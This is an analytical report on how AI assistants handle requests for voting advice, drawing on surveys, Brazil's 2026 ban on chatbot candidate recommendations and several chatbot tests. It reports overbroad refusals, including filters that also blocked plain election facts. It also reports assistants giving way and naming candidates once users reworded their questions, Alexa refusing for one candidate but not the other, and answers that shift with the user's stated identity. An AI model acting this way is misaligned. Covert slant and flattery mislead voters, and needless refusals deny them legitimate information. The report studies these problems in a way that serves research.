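# Should AI assistants decline, balance or answer when asked how to vote?

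## What voters ask and how an assistant can respond

People increasingly use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to follow politics. Some ask an assistant to explain a ballot measure or check a rumour. Others ask whom to vote for, or which side of a political dispute is right. The companies that build assistants have to decide how they should answer this second kind of question. Governments have begun to take an interest too, and Brazil bans assistants from recommending candidates. The problem is partly a practical one of accuracy and bias, and partly an older question about who may influence a citizen's judgement, and by what means.

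Three days before a national election, a hypothetical voter named Ruth tells an assistant that she wants lower taxes on small businesses, tighter limits on immigration and faster cuts in carbon emissions. No party on her ballot offers all three. She asks whom to vote for, and the assistant could respond in any of four ways.

The assistant can decline, telling Ruth that it does not advise people on how to vote and perhaps pointing her to the election office or a newspaper's voter guide. She gets neither a recommendation nor a comparison of the parties from the assistant.

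With balanced presentation, the assistant sets out what each party proposes on taxes, immigration and climate, gives the main arguments for and against in similar detail, and leaves the choice to Ruth.

Matching goes further by naming the party that best fits the voter's stated views and priorities. The assistant might say that Party A agrees with her on taxes and immigration and Party B on climate, so A fits better unless she cares more about climate than about the other two issues together. Voting advice applications do something similar without a chatbot, using a published formula to compare a voter's questionnaire answers with parties' positions.

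Endorsement means that the assistant names the party it judges best, whatever Ruth thinks. An assistant that ranks climate policy above every other issue might pick Party B, and Ruth's wish for lower taxes would not change its answer.

People who want an assistant to "just answer" could mean matching or endorsement. A match is a claim about how Ruth's views relate to the parties' platforms, and she can check it. If Party A in fact plans to raise taxes on small businesses, for example, the match may be wrong. An endorsement also includes a judgement about what matters most, which someone who knew every detail of the platforms could still reject. An assistant could therefore use the same facts to match Ruth to Party A and endorse Party B. However, Ruth never said how much climate matters to her compared with immigration, and if an assistant fills that gap with its own weighting without telling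 her, the match becomes partly an endorsement.

### Four requests, and questions of fact

Ruth's wording also matters. "Who should I vote for?" is ambiguous because she may want the party that suits her or the party that would be best for the country, and a friend would probably ask which she meant. If she asks "Who fits my views?", she clearly wants a match. If she asks "Who would you vote for?", she is asking for an endorsement. "Is this policy right?" need not involve a candidate. Whether the country should tax carbon, for instance, depends partly on evidence (how far the tax cuts emissions) and partly on values (how much today's drivers owe to people not yet born), so an assistant could be firm about the evidence and leave the values open. All four are direct requests, meaning that the user asks for a political choice and not only for information.

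Voters also ask factual questions. States United's *AI and Elections* gives typical ones: how to register, when the primary is, where the polling place is, and who is on the ballot for governor. Election offices can confirm the answers, so researchers can grade assistants on them. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models across ten US states and two languages in June 2026. It compared their replies to ordinary voter questions with complete answers compiled from official sources. In English, 29% of the replies were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12% were outdated or wrong in ways that could mislead a voter. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The share of accurate and complete replies was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. The researchers deliberately chose states with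 recent rule changes, lawsuits and controversies, so the typical error rate is probably lower.

Nobody could compile an answer key for "Who should I vote for?" In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported on the day before the midterms that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and also recommending candidates. Better data would fix the factual errors but would not settle whether chatbots should recommend candidates at all.

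### How many people ask, and what they want

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in mid-October 2026, only 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections, although about half of adults use chatbots for something (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The local news site Fingerlakes1 reported in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) that, among that 8%, three quarters wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for.

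Forty per cent of 8% is about 3% of American adults, or roughly eight million people. This estimate is rough because it rests on 427 respondents, with a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points within that group. "Suggestions about how to choose" could also include voters who want a method for deciding as well as those who want the name of a candidate.

British figures are in the same range. *How AI is shaping elections*, by Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, reports a 2026 survey of 2,137 UK adults in which 4.5% had used AI to help decide whom to vote for and another 14.1% were open to doing so in future. One in five used chatbots as a source of political information, compared with 9% in a different sample in 2024. But 93% of the 2026 respondents had tried a chatbot, which suggests they were unusually comfortable with the technology, so the true figures for Britain may be lower.

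Age makes a clear difference in the American surveys. In May 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters how they expected to learn about candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, published by Caucus AI, reports that 15% thought they were likely to use a chatbot. The share was 21% among voters under 35 and 8% among those over 65. Caucus AI makes a tool for tracking chatbots' answers, so it has a commercial interest in the topic, but one of its findings gives less cause for alarm. Voters who had not decided which party to back for Congress were less likely than committed voters to plan on using a chatbot (9%), and they are presumably the easiest to sway.

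In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 US adults, 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for. This was the majority view among Republicans, Democrats and independents. In Britain, Yousefi and colleagues found that respondents generally trusted AI for political information but not for help with voting decisions.

Voters who do ask mostly say they are short of time. *Who should I vote for?*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer in July 2026, describes several of them. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in California, faced 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded his ballot to Claude, asked which candidates fitted his values, narrowed the field to two, talked through the strategy and finished the whole ballot in under half an hour. Rikki Powers of Baltimore spent about 20 hours researching his previous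 ballot but only one hour on this one, including time checking the links Claude supplied. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), other voters said they used chatbots for minor races with little news coverage, where they may otherwise have to guess.

They also wanted the candidates sorted by their own standards, and several had to push to get this. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot and asked Claude, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude declined. When she asked instead for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options, Claude described each race in detail. It also advised her to vote in the mayoral primary for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, to help keep a Republican out of the top two places. In Atlanta, Chris Johnson asked ChatGPT which candidate in the Republican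 primary was the most libertarian. ChatGPT resisted at first, but named one after he told it to go by the candidates' voting history.

Adam Johnson of West Virginia told NPR that ChatGPT had once refused to discuss politics. In September 2026 it said it should not tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose, and the conversation lasted for hours.

In each of these conversations, the assistant first refused and then did something close to matching. The advice on Bass is a borderline case because Claude named one of two plausible candidates, but it did so to serve a goal that Taylor had supplied. None of these voters is reported to have asked which candidate the assistant itself preferred. Reporters sought out these few people because they used chatbots, so their experiences can't show how common the pattern is.

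Their satisfaction is also weak evidence that the advice was good. Siebelink called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done". Chris Johnson "felt a bit lazy" and was not sure that everything he had read was correct. Adam Johnson described ChatGPT as "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a voter's existing leanings, leaving the voter more confident without having learned much. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies political persuasion by AI, similarly warned the Inquirer's readers about AI mirroring users' biases, though he had himself uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates matched his values.

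### How a model comes to answer as it does

Taylor got a refusal and a recommendation from the same program. The way these programs work makes that less strange than it sounds.

Each assistant runs on a language model, a program that continues text. The model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next, given the text so far. It then picks one, adds it and repeats until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers that the developer sets by training.

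Training begins with an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. The model predicts each next word, and after each batch of predictions an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable. The text is full of opinions, so the model learns which ones tend to follow which questions, even though nobody enters an opinion on immigration, for example, at this stage. A July 2026 opinion piece in The New Republic attributed the leftward lean that testers have found in most chatbots largely to a similar lean in English-language writing online. That is plausible, though later stages of training could contribute too.

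Developers then train the model on graded replies. People, or other models following written rules, score sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Models largely learn to decline or present balanced information through this training. If graders mark down every reply that picks a party, the model becomes less likely to pick one, though a reworded question can still get it to do so. Developers may also intend the difference between Taylor's two replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has said that users should get balanced responses that help them reach their own conclusions, and a comparison based on the user's criteria arguably qualifies.

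Besides its training, a model's replies depend on the system prompt, a text that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's first message, usually where the user can't see it. Changing this text requires no retraining and can change the replies substantially. The New Republic recalled that xAI, Elon Musk's company, once used the system prompt to tell its chatbot Grok not to name Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation. In July 2025, after xAI rewrote the prompt to welcome politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler for part of a day.

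The same calculation takes in everything else in the conversation, including Ruth's stated views, her phrasing, any web pages the assistant looks up, and earlier chats if it keeps a memory of them. The program also usually picks each next word at random, with likelier words given better odds, so Ruth could ask twice and get two different replies. De la Fuente and colleagues put each question to each model only once and warned for this reason that small gaps between models mean little. They also reached most of the models through the interface for software developers, which may lack the system prompts, filters and election safeguards of the consumer apps.

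Answers also vary over time. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has noted that behaviour changes with each new release. Researchers at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen leading models almost daily around the 2024 US election. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that they found the answers "sensitive to steering", and that the traits the models associated with each candidate drifted over the months. MIT researchers were also studying the 2026 elections when Hsu reported on their work in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. They thought it too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias, but Adam Berinsky, one of the project's leaders, was already clear that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

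### Three principles

A developer can steer a model towards any of the four responses, though it cannot guarantee one every time, so someone has to decide which one Ruth should get. Three ideas from political philosophy bear on that decision. Liberal neutrality is the principle that political power should not favour one contested view of the good life over another. It appears to support declining or presenting a balance of views, provided that a private company's assistant counts as political power. Perfectionism is the view that institutions may promote what is truly good even where citizens disagree about it. It allows an assistant to try to make Ruth a better citizen, or conceivably to tell her which party is right. Epistemic paternalism means controlling what information people receive, without consulting them, so that they form better beliefs. A developer may be practising it when its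 assistant doesn't give Ruth a match for fear that she would rely on the match too much.

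## Declining to answer

If Ruth's assistant declines, what she is left with depends on how the developer has built the refusal.

The least precise way to decline is a filter, a separate program that checks each message before the model replies. If it detects an election topic, the assistant shows a fixed text instead. Google's restrictions on Gemini in 2024 seemed to work like this. When users asked about an election, Gemini replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested Google Search. A filter is predictable and cheap to run, and the developer doesn't have to trust the model to judge each case. However, a filter is bad at distinguishing "Who should I vote for?" from "When do the polls close?", so it often blocks both, and Ruth would get a link at most.

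With a trained refusal, the model reads the whole request and writes the refusal itself, so it can decline to recommend a candidate and still explain when the polls close. *Boca de IA* (2026), a report by ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, includes an example. In May the institute asked DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, who would make the best governor of São Paulo. DeepSeek apologised, said the answer depended on political judgement and personal preference, and suggested consulting the electoral courts and comparing the candidates' programmes. ITS Rio's report on an earlier round of tests, *Como as IAs recomendam voto nas eleições de 2026* (2026), includes a more helpful refusal, in which Claude named no presidential candidate but offered to compare programmes, explain politicians' records or summarise debates. Ruth could learn a lot from that, but only if she sent a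 second message and knew what to ask for.

In other replies, the assistant refuses to recommend anyone but still lists the candidates. In July Claude told ITS Rio's testers that the vote was a personal decision and that it would not tell them whom to choose. It then gave what it called a neutral overview, starting with President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. This is only partly declining, because the voter still gets some of a comparison, shaped by somebody's choice and ordering of names and facts. Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, went further in May. When the testers asked who would be the best governor of São Paulo, it replied that the strongest name was Tarcísio de Freitas, citing polls and a betting market that gave him an 82.5% chance of winning. That reply is about who will probably win, but a voter in a hurry could easily take it as an answer to who would govern best.

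### Brazil's ban on recommendations

Most governments have left the choice between these replies to developers, but Brazil has not. Its Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs national elections and issues the detailed rules for them. On 2 March 2026, the court's seven judges unanimously adopted *Resolução nº 23.755*, which amended the campaign rules for October's general election.

The new paragraph 1-C of article 28 applies to companies that offer AI systems. They may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances of parties. Nor may they give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, whether directly or indirectly. All of this holds "even if requested by the user". (The same paragraph bans sexual imagery of candidates and campaign material that depicts political violence against women.)

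Endorsement is plainly illegal under this text. Matching almost certainly is too, since an assistant that tells Ruth which party fits her views has recommended one at her request. Balanced presentation may be lawful, but someone could argue that "indirectly" covers any comparison that makes one candidate look worse, so only a reply that names no candidate or party is clearly safe.

Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the resolution, wrote that paragraph 1-C was meant to stop algorithms from interfering in how voters decide. In the same opinion, he praised campaigning in what he called the "real world", which he considered immune to algorithms and online manipulation. The resolution loosened some rules there, for example by expressly allowing campaigners to hand out leaflets in streets and parks. The court was thus fairly relaxed about people trying to sway each other's votes, but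 objected to a company's software doing so.

The resolution also requires internet companies to write compliance plans with measurable indicators and deadlines. A company that wants to sell election advertising must do so to get the court's accreditation. Paragraph 1-C itself has no penalty.

### What the Boca de IA tests counted

ITS Rio has tested assistants against this rule since March. Its project is called *Boca de IA*, a play on *boca de urna*, a Brazilian term for canvassing outside polling stations. The researchers opened a new free account with each of seven assistants and put every question in a fresh conversation, so that earlier chats could not affect the replies. They asked who was running for president, whom to vote for, who the best candidate was, and who was best on crime, health and the economy. They also asked who would make the best governor in each of five states. One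 further question, unrelated to ranking, was about the reliability of Brazil's voting machines.

The researchers ran the first round in March, before the court published the resolution, and the second in May. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato* (2026) reported that by the fourth round, in July, the researchers were asking about governors in all of Brazil's 26 states and its federal district. The table gives the share of replies that the researchers judged to contain a ranking.

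| Assistant | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 85% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 90% |

Assistants ranked candidates more often after the court forbade it, but only because of Meta AI. The average of the other six fell slightly between March and May, from about 77% to 74%. According to ITS Rio, Meta AI systematically blocked political questions in March, though the sample replies read like polite trained refusals with an offer of help. Voters had been getting these refusals for months when Meta replaced the underlying model in a routine update in early April. By May, every reply contained a list, table or ranking of candidates, and some had a section on "what the networks say" that drew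 on Instagram and Facebook profiles. ITS Rio suggests that the new model may have caused the change, which seems likely.

The samples are also small. Nearly all the percentages for March and May fit eleven replies per assistant, so DeepSeek's fall from 73% to 36% would be a fall from eight replies to four. That could be chance, and DeepSeek was back up to 85% by July. The July average isn't directly comparable either, because that round had many more replies about governors, which contained rankings more often (93%) than replies about the presidency (81%). With May's mix of questions, the July average would be roughly 86%, so there was probably a real but smaller increase. To address these limits, ITS Rio now collects replies daily and offers the archive to other researchers, according to its project site, *Boca de IA*.

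A bigger difficulty is that the institute defined "ranking" broadly. It found the resolution's four verbs unclear and had no settled case law to go by, so it counted any ordering of candidates, even a list that followed the polls. By July, it also counted replies that singled out one candidate or mentioned only a few without explaining the choice. Claude's 100% in July therefore doesn't mean that it told anyone how to vote. Every time the testers asked for the best candidate, Claude began by declining to give an opinion, and the researchers counted the reply because of the overview that followed.

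It is hard to list names without putting them in some order. An alphabetical list with equal space for everyone might have passed, but in the first round the assistants mostly followed the polls or gave no criterion. There were also eleven questions in May, excluding the one about voting machines, which suggests that the count included "Who are the candidates for president?" If so, an assistant could fail the test by answering a factual question.

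The 90% figure thus covers very different kinds of reply. In May, when the testers asked who was best on crime, Grok advised them to regard Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best proven record of reducing violence at state level, and suggested Flávio Bolsonaro for those who wanted a tougher national line. That is close to endorsing one candidate and then matching another to voters' preferences, which seems to be what the court wanted to prevent. Because the figures put this reply in the same category as a list with a disclaimer, they are a poor measure of how often assistants tell Brazilians whom to choose, though a reasonable one of compliance with the strictest reading of the rule.

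### Naming Lula first

The order in which AI assistants name candidates can matter even when they don't recommend one. Just before the first round of voting, Caparroz (2026), in *IAs evitam indicar voto, mas Lula aparece antes de Flávio Bolsonaro*, reported on a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and think tank. The study found that the assistants avoided recommending a candidate, but Lula came before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the replies that named both leading contenders.

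The study does not treat this as a sign of political preference, and there are ordinary explanations for it. Lula was the sitting president and led most of the polls that assistants quoted in the spring, so an assistant that starts with the incumbent or the front-runner will nearly always start with him, whatever its leanings. To find out whether preference also played a part, researchers would need to check whether the order flips in races where the incumbent or poll leader is from the right.

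Even if the order of names in an assistant's reply has an innocent cause, it could still influence votes. Some American states rotate the order of names on the ballot because the first name may get a few extra votes. Brazilians vote by typing a candidate's number into a machine that doesn't list the names, so an assistant that lists them could introduce an order effect that the ballot avoids. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. A developer could easily address most of the concern by shuffling the names and telling the user so.

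Other groups tested assistants during the campaign and found more than ordering. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that the campaign group Eko found false information and personalised replies. Lopes's newspaper, the Correio Braziliense, ran its own test and found that platforms differed. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) describes a much larger survey, which also found assistants suggesting candidates. It covered 1,679 conversations and 18,360 replies, or about eleven replies per conversation. Long conversations are probably a better guide to real use than ITS Rio's single questions, since a user can rephrase after a refusal.

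InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, found that some AI replies to election questions reinforced distrust of the electoral system, as reported in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* (Mori, 2026). An assistant can reinforce this distrust while fully obeying a ban on recommending candidates.

### Enforcement up to the October vote

The court first demanded plans from technology companies with more than five million users in Brazil, according to Sacchitiello (2026) in *TSE exige documentação de big techs sobre Eleições*. Eleven platforms sent documents, and Mendes (2026) reported in *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* that these described labels for AI-generated content and ways of avoiding vote recommendations.

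In July four civil society groups, including Conectas and Article 19, asked the electoral prosecutors to sue over the behaviour of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The prosecutors opened an inquiry instead. Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* reported in September that the prosecutors had asked the makers of these four chatbots, Claude and Perplexity to respond to the published tests. Of those six companies, OpenAI, Google and X had filed plans with the court.

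On 27 August the prosecutors also asked the court what it had learned from its own meetings with the companies. The court's anti-disinformation unit replied on 2 September that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when users asked for a recommendation, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026). The newsletter disagreed, citing a new study of eight chatbots.

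Less than two months earlier, ITS Rio had found rankings in 90% of replies. Assistants may have changed in between, but different standards could also explain the gap. If the court's staff were looking for replies that told voters whom to choose, they would have seen many polite refusals. ITS Rio's researchers counted the rankings that followed such refusals. A company trying to obey the rule in September would have had trouble telling which standard applied.

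The court had few ways to make companies comply. Bahia Notícias noted that the court was short of staff and had no direct penalty to impose. Only Meta and Kwai, which sell election advertising, could lose their accreditation. Violations are also hard to prove, because replies vary so much that a company can always dismiss a screenshot as a fluke. In practice, enforcement depended on a party or the prosecutors bringing a case.

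The cases brought between the first round on 4 October and the runoff on 25 October were mainly about social media feeds. *MPE pede multa à Meta por descumprir ordem do TSE* (Fontes, 2026) reported on 22 October that prosecutors wanted Meta fined up to R$1 million a day for disobeying a court order. They cited problems with AI and with how Meta distributed political content. The next day, Judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva gave Meta and X 24 hours to hand over information about their use of AI, criteria for distributing posts, advertising and automatic translation. *X e Meta têm 24h para esclarecer ao TSE suposto favorecimento* (Mendes, 2026) explained that this order came in an action Lula's side brought over the alleged favouring of profiles that supported Flávio Bolsonaro.

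A feed that promotes one side's posts raises some of the same worries as a chatbot that recommends a candidate. Neither of these steps settled whether an assistant that lists candidates in poll order has "ranked" them. The election is now over and, as far as public reporting shows, no court has ruled on the question.

### Google's retreat from blocking

Google imposed a similar restriction on itself without a court order. In December 2023 it announced that it would limit the election questions its chatbot answered, citing an abundance of caution. It applied the limits in the United States and India in early 2024 and later extended them to other AI products. In March 2025, well after the 2024 elections, the news site TechCrunch found that Google's Gemini chatbot still refused many political questions and sometimes failed or declined to say who the American president was.

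A year later, Gemini's free version in Brazil no longer blocked the topic and refused only to recommend a candidate. In the March 2026 tests, ITS Rio asked it whom to vote for. It replied that it had no political opinions and no right to vote, then gave the election dates, a list of likely candidates with Lula at the top, and some advice on how to choose. It also offered to look up the user's polling station. Google may well keep tighter limits in other countries or products.

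Google and Meta, two of the largest companies in the field, each ran a broad block and later dropped it. A blocked assistant looks broken next to a rival that answers, which was probably reason enough, and neither company appears to have acted for the sake of voters' rights. This is a practical problem for anyone who favours declining as a policy, because a voluntary refusal lasts only as long as the company finds it worthwhile.

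### The case for declining

The best argument for declining is that it prevents an assistant from recommending the wrong candidate or letting its own weighting of the issues shape a recommendation. It also prevents the assistant from passing on a small bias to millions of people at once, a danger that experiments on persuasion by chatbots make harder to dismiss. Factual errors are also a concern. ITS Rio found them in only about 4% of replies in both March and May, but some were serious. In March, Perplexity denied that Brazil had a presidential election in 2026, and DeepSeek listed a civil society organisation as a presidential candidate.

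Declining also looks fair. Every voter gets the same reply and the assistant discusses no candidate, so nobody has to decide what counts as balance. This appeals to a company that expects complaints from all sides. But while declining helps the company avoid a scandal, it leaves voters who needed help to fill in their ballots without it.

What a voter loses depends on the kind of refusal. A filter like Google's can block plain facts as well as advice. A trained refusal that refers her to a good source leaves her better informed, provided the source has the information she needs. In May, ITS Rio's testers received a reply from Gemini that candidates would register their official programmes only closer to the election. A Brazilian whom DeepSeek sent to the court's website that month to compare programmes would therefore have found few there.

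Declining to answer also affects candidates unequally. Most Brazilians already know who Lula is, but far fewer have heard of Samara Martins or Hertz Dias, who were running for small left-wing parties. An assistant that says nothing about any candidate leaves them as obscure as before. Lists of candidates were hardly better for them. ITS Rio found that few assistants mentioned such candidates, so the replies mostly gave more attention to people who were already well known. A complete list would help lesser-known candidates, but very few replies contained one.

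### Unequal refusals

All of this assumes that an assistant declines consistently. The worst failures happen when it declines for only one side. In September 2024, users found that Amazon's Alexa refused to give reasons to vote for Donald Trump, saying it didn't promote candidates, but readily gave reasons to vote for Kamala Harris. Amazon called this an error and fixed it. Each reply might have been defensible alone, but together they amounted to a recommendation, and a user who asked about only one candidate couldn't have noticed.

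Testers can catch this kind of unequal treatment by asking the same question about each candidate and comparing the replies. The studies in Brazil mostly asked open questions such as "Who is the best candidate?", which can't reveal it. An assistant could therefore score well on ITS Rio's measure and still refuse to criticise one party while criticising another.

Refusals also affect users unequally. In March, a Brazilian who opened Meta AI got no names, while one who opened Grok got a ranking every time. Mia Taylor and Chris Johnson got past their refusals by rewording their questions, but someone who accepts the first refusal gets no answer, and she may be the person with the least help elsewhere. In this respect, a refusal that gives way on the second attempt is less fair than one that never does, or than an assistant that answers everybody.

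Another common objection is that voters turned away by a careful assistant will go to a worse source. This is plausible but almost entirely untested, since no study described here tracked what people did after a refusal. Some presumably go to a newspaper or a well-made voter guide and end up better off. Others may try a less careful chatbot or guess. An experiment could settle much of this by randomly giving voters a refusal, a refusal with a specific link, or a full comparison, then checking where they went and what they knew on polling day. Until someone runs it, the objection is a good reason for developers to improve their assistants' referrals, but not much reason to stop declining.

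### Whether a total ban is too broad

Brazil's rule is stricter than any of these arguments for declining requires. Suppose a Brazilian voter asks which candidates for governor have promised to build a hospital in her town. If only one has, a truthful answer would single out that candidate, which the resolution arguably forbids even though she asked. The ban on indirectly disfavouring anyone is broader still. Claude's July overview mentioned the *mensalão*, a vote-buying scandal that damaged Lula's first government. The scandal is well documented and relevant to the choice, but it reflects badly on Lula. Leaving out every such fact would make an assistant much less useful to voters.

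By including the phrase "even if requested by the user", the court also treats two quite different acts alike, and the difference seems important. A company that pushes a candidate on people who asked for a recipe is interfering with their votes. Sorting the candidates by a voter's own criteria, because she asked for it, is more like clerical work. The two acts differ whether or not it is paternalistic to withhold that help.

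The court's stated aim was to keep algorithms out of the voter's decision, and that aim still applies when the voter asks for advice. She chooses to ask, but neither she nor the losing candidate can see how the model selects and weighs facts. Nunes Marques also named equality among the principles behind the electoral rules, and a hidden bias in a widely used assistant would violate that principle even if users had asked for the reply. The restriction applies only to companies, so voters can still argue, campaigns can still persuade and newspapers can still publish comparisons. A defender could add that a simple ban is easier to enforce than a rule that requires judging whether each comparison was fair.

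The first part of this answer is a good reason to forbid endorsements and to be wary of any match whose workings the voter can't inspect. It is a much weaker argument against a list of who has promised what, with a source for each entry, because the voter can check that herself. The prohibition has not turned out to be simple, which weakens the point about enforcement. After six months, the court's staff and ITS Rio still disagreed about whether assistants obeyed it.

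A narrower rule could forbid an assistant from naming its own choice or favouring a candidate unasked, and require it to treat parallel questions about rival candidates alike. It could let the assistant answer the question about the hospital, as long as the assistant names every candidate who made the promise. Inspectors could test each part of the rule by sending matched pairs of questions. This is more work than searching replies for a list of names, but it would catch the Alexa case and still let the voter get her answer.

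## Presenting the options evenly

If Ruth's assistant sets out the options instead of declining, it has to decide which parties to include, what order to put them in, how much to say about each, whose wording to use, and which claims to state as fact. Any of these choices can bias a reply that looks fair.

Suppose seven parties are standing where Ruth lives. Covering all seven makes for a long reply, much of it about parties that will win nothing, while covering only the big ones helps to keep the others small. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, compare this to how Wikipedia's editors must decide which views are too fringe for an article. They point to a rule based on how many people share a view. If a reply has room for k positions in a population of n, any like-minded group of at least n/k people should be represented. With room for four positions,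 the rule guarantees a place to any view shared by at least a quarter of voters, but not to a party with 15% support.

The order of the issues matters as well as the order of the parties. Party A agrees with Ruth on taxes and immigration, so a reply that starts there will make A look like the natural choice before she gets to climate. According to *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025), users of voting advice applications tend to give early questions more weight and often skip later ones, which a dishonest designer could exploit to help a party. People skimming a chatbot's reply probably do much the same. The order of clauses within a sentence also matters. "Party A's tax plan is popular, but economists doubt it will work" leaves a worse impression than the same facts in reverse order. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call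 this kind of slant covert political bias, because no single sentence is false or openly partisan.

Equal length is easy to check but doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A party with one big idea needs less space than a party with a detailed programme, and a paragraph full of caveats helps a party less than a paragraph of arguments for it. Phan and colleagues give an example from religion, in which each of two replies might seem acceptable if read alone. They asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and got a ten-point list. When they made the same request about Islam, the model began by refusing a "blanket attack", then offered a shorter critique and stressed the difference between criticising ideas and condemning Muslims.

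Word choice can also favor one side. Party A might describe its immigration policy as securing the border, while its opponents might describe it as shutting out refugees. An assistant can use each party's own words, which makes every party look good, or look for a plain description such as "would issue a third fewer work visas". The plain description is usually better, but some disputes are partly about what to call things, and no neutral term exists.

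Finally, the assistant has to separate facts from values. A question's phrasing can make this harder, so *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI replies about the news, applies different standards to different kinds of question. If Ruth asked why Party B wants to wreck small businesses, then under the standard for loaded questions the assistant should correct the premise by explaining what Party B's tax plan does, without overcorrecting and defending the party.

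### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that perfect neutrality is impossible, but that developers can approximate it in eight ways. Four apply to a single reply, three to one system's overall behavior, and one to all the AI systems people use.

| Technique | What it would mean for Ruth | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
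| Refusal | The assistant gives no answer | She learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It tells her something related, such as how many seats each party holds | It can frustrate her, and the chosen fact may hint at a preference |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable position | The reply is long, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the reply as slanted | The slant can still sway her |
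| Uniform neutrality | It answers everyone alike and treats rival parties alike | It can't adapt to her needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It shares the leanings of whoever is asking | It reinforces what she already thinks |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings and their likely sources | Knowing about a bias doesn't cancel its influence |
| Neutrality through diversity | She can choose among assistants with different leanings | She has to know the leanings and sort out contradictory answers |

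Refusal is a form of declining, and reasonable pluralism is balanced presentation. Reflective neutrality resembles matching but goes further, because the assistant would also describe immigration itself in the way it expects Ruth to like. This approach keeps the assistant neutral between users but gives up neutrality between parties.

It is also incompatible with uniform neutrality, which Fisher and colleagues write as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L). This means the model's reply to question x should be about the same whether it has background information K or L about the user. Dai and Xiao (2025) argue in *Embracing Contradiction* that developers should keep conflicting measures like these, because each captures something people mean by neutrality, and a model tuned to a single score tends to learn shortcuts. This is good advice for testing, but a developer still has to decide which measure to prioritize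 when Ruth asks her question.

Fisher and colleagues also decided which technique suited each kind of question, then checked which ones four models used. GPT-4o came closest to their choices, answering 88.6% of factual questions about voting directly and giving several viewpoints on 99.3% of political opinion questions. DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21% of the opinion questions and Meta's Llama 3.3 on about 8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious, and presented several viewpoints on 69% of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a plain answer. These models are now well out of date. GPT-4o also classified the replies, including its own, and human checkers agreed with its labels on only 75% of a small sample.

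### Answers that change with the user

To test for uniform neutrality, researchers ask a question, ask it again with a detail about the user added, and compare the replies. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did this in the MIT study, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They wrote 573 questions and asked each one in 22 ways, sometimes adding a line such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Between late July and mid-November 2024 they collected more than 16 million replies, according to Kulp.

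All the models analysed changed their answers to some degree. Google's Gemini models changed theirs most, followed by Claude models and then OpenAI's. Answers about the candidates, campaign events and the significance of the election were the most affected.

Some of this sensitivity may be harmless. If Ruth mentions that she owns a bakery, a good reply will say more about small-business taxes. But if the account of Party B's record in government gets harsher because she calls herself a conservative, the assistant is telling her what it expects her to believe. The overall sensitivity figures don't distinguish between these cases.

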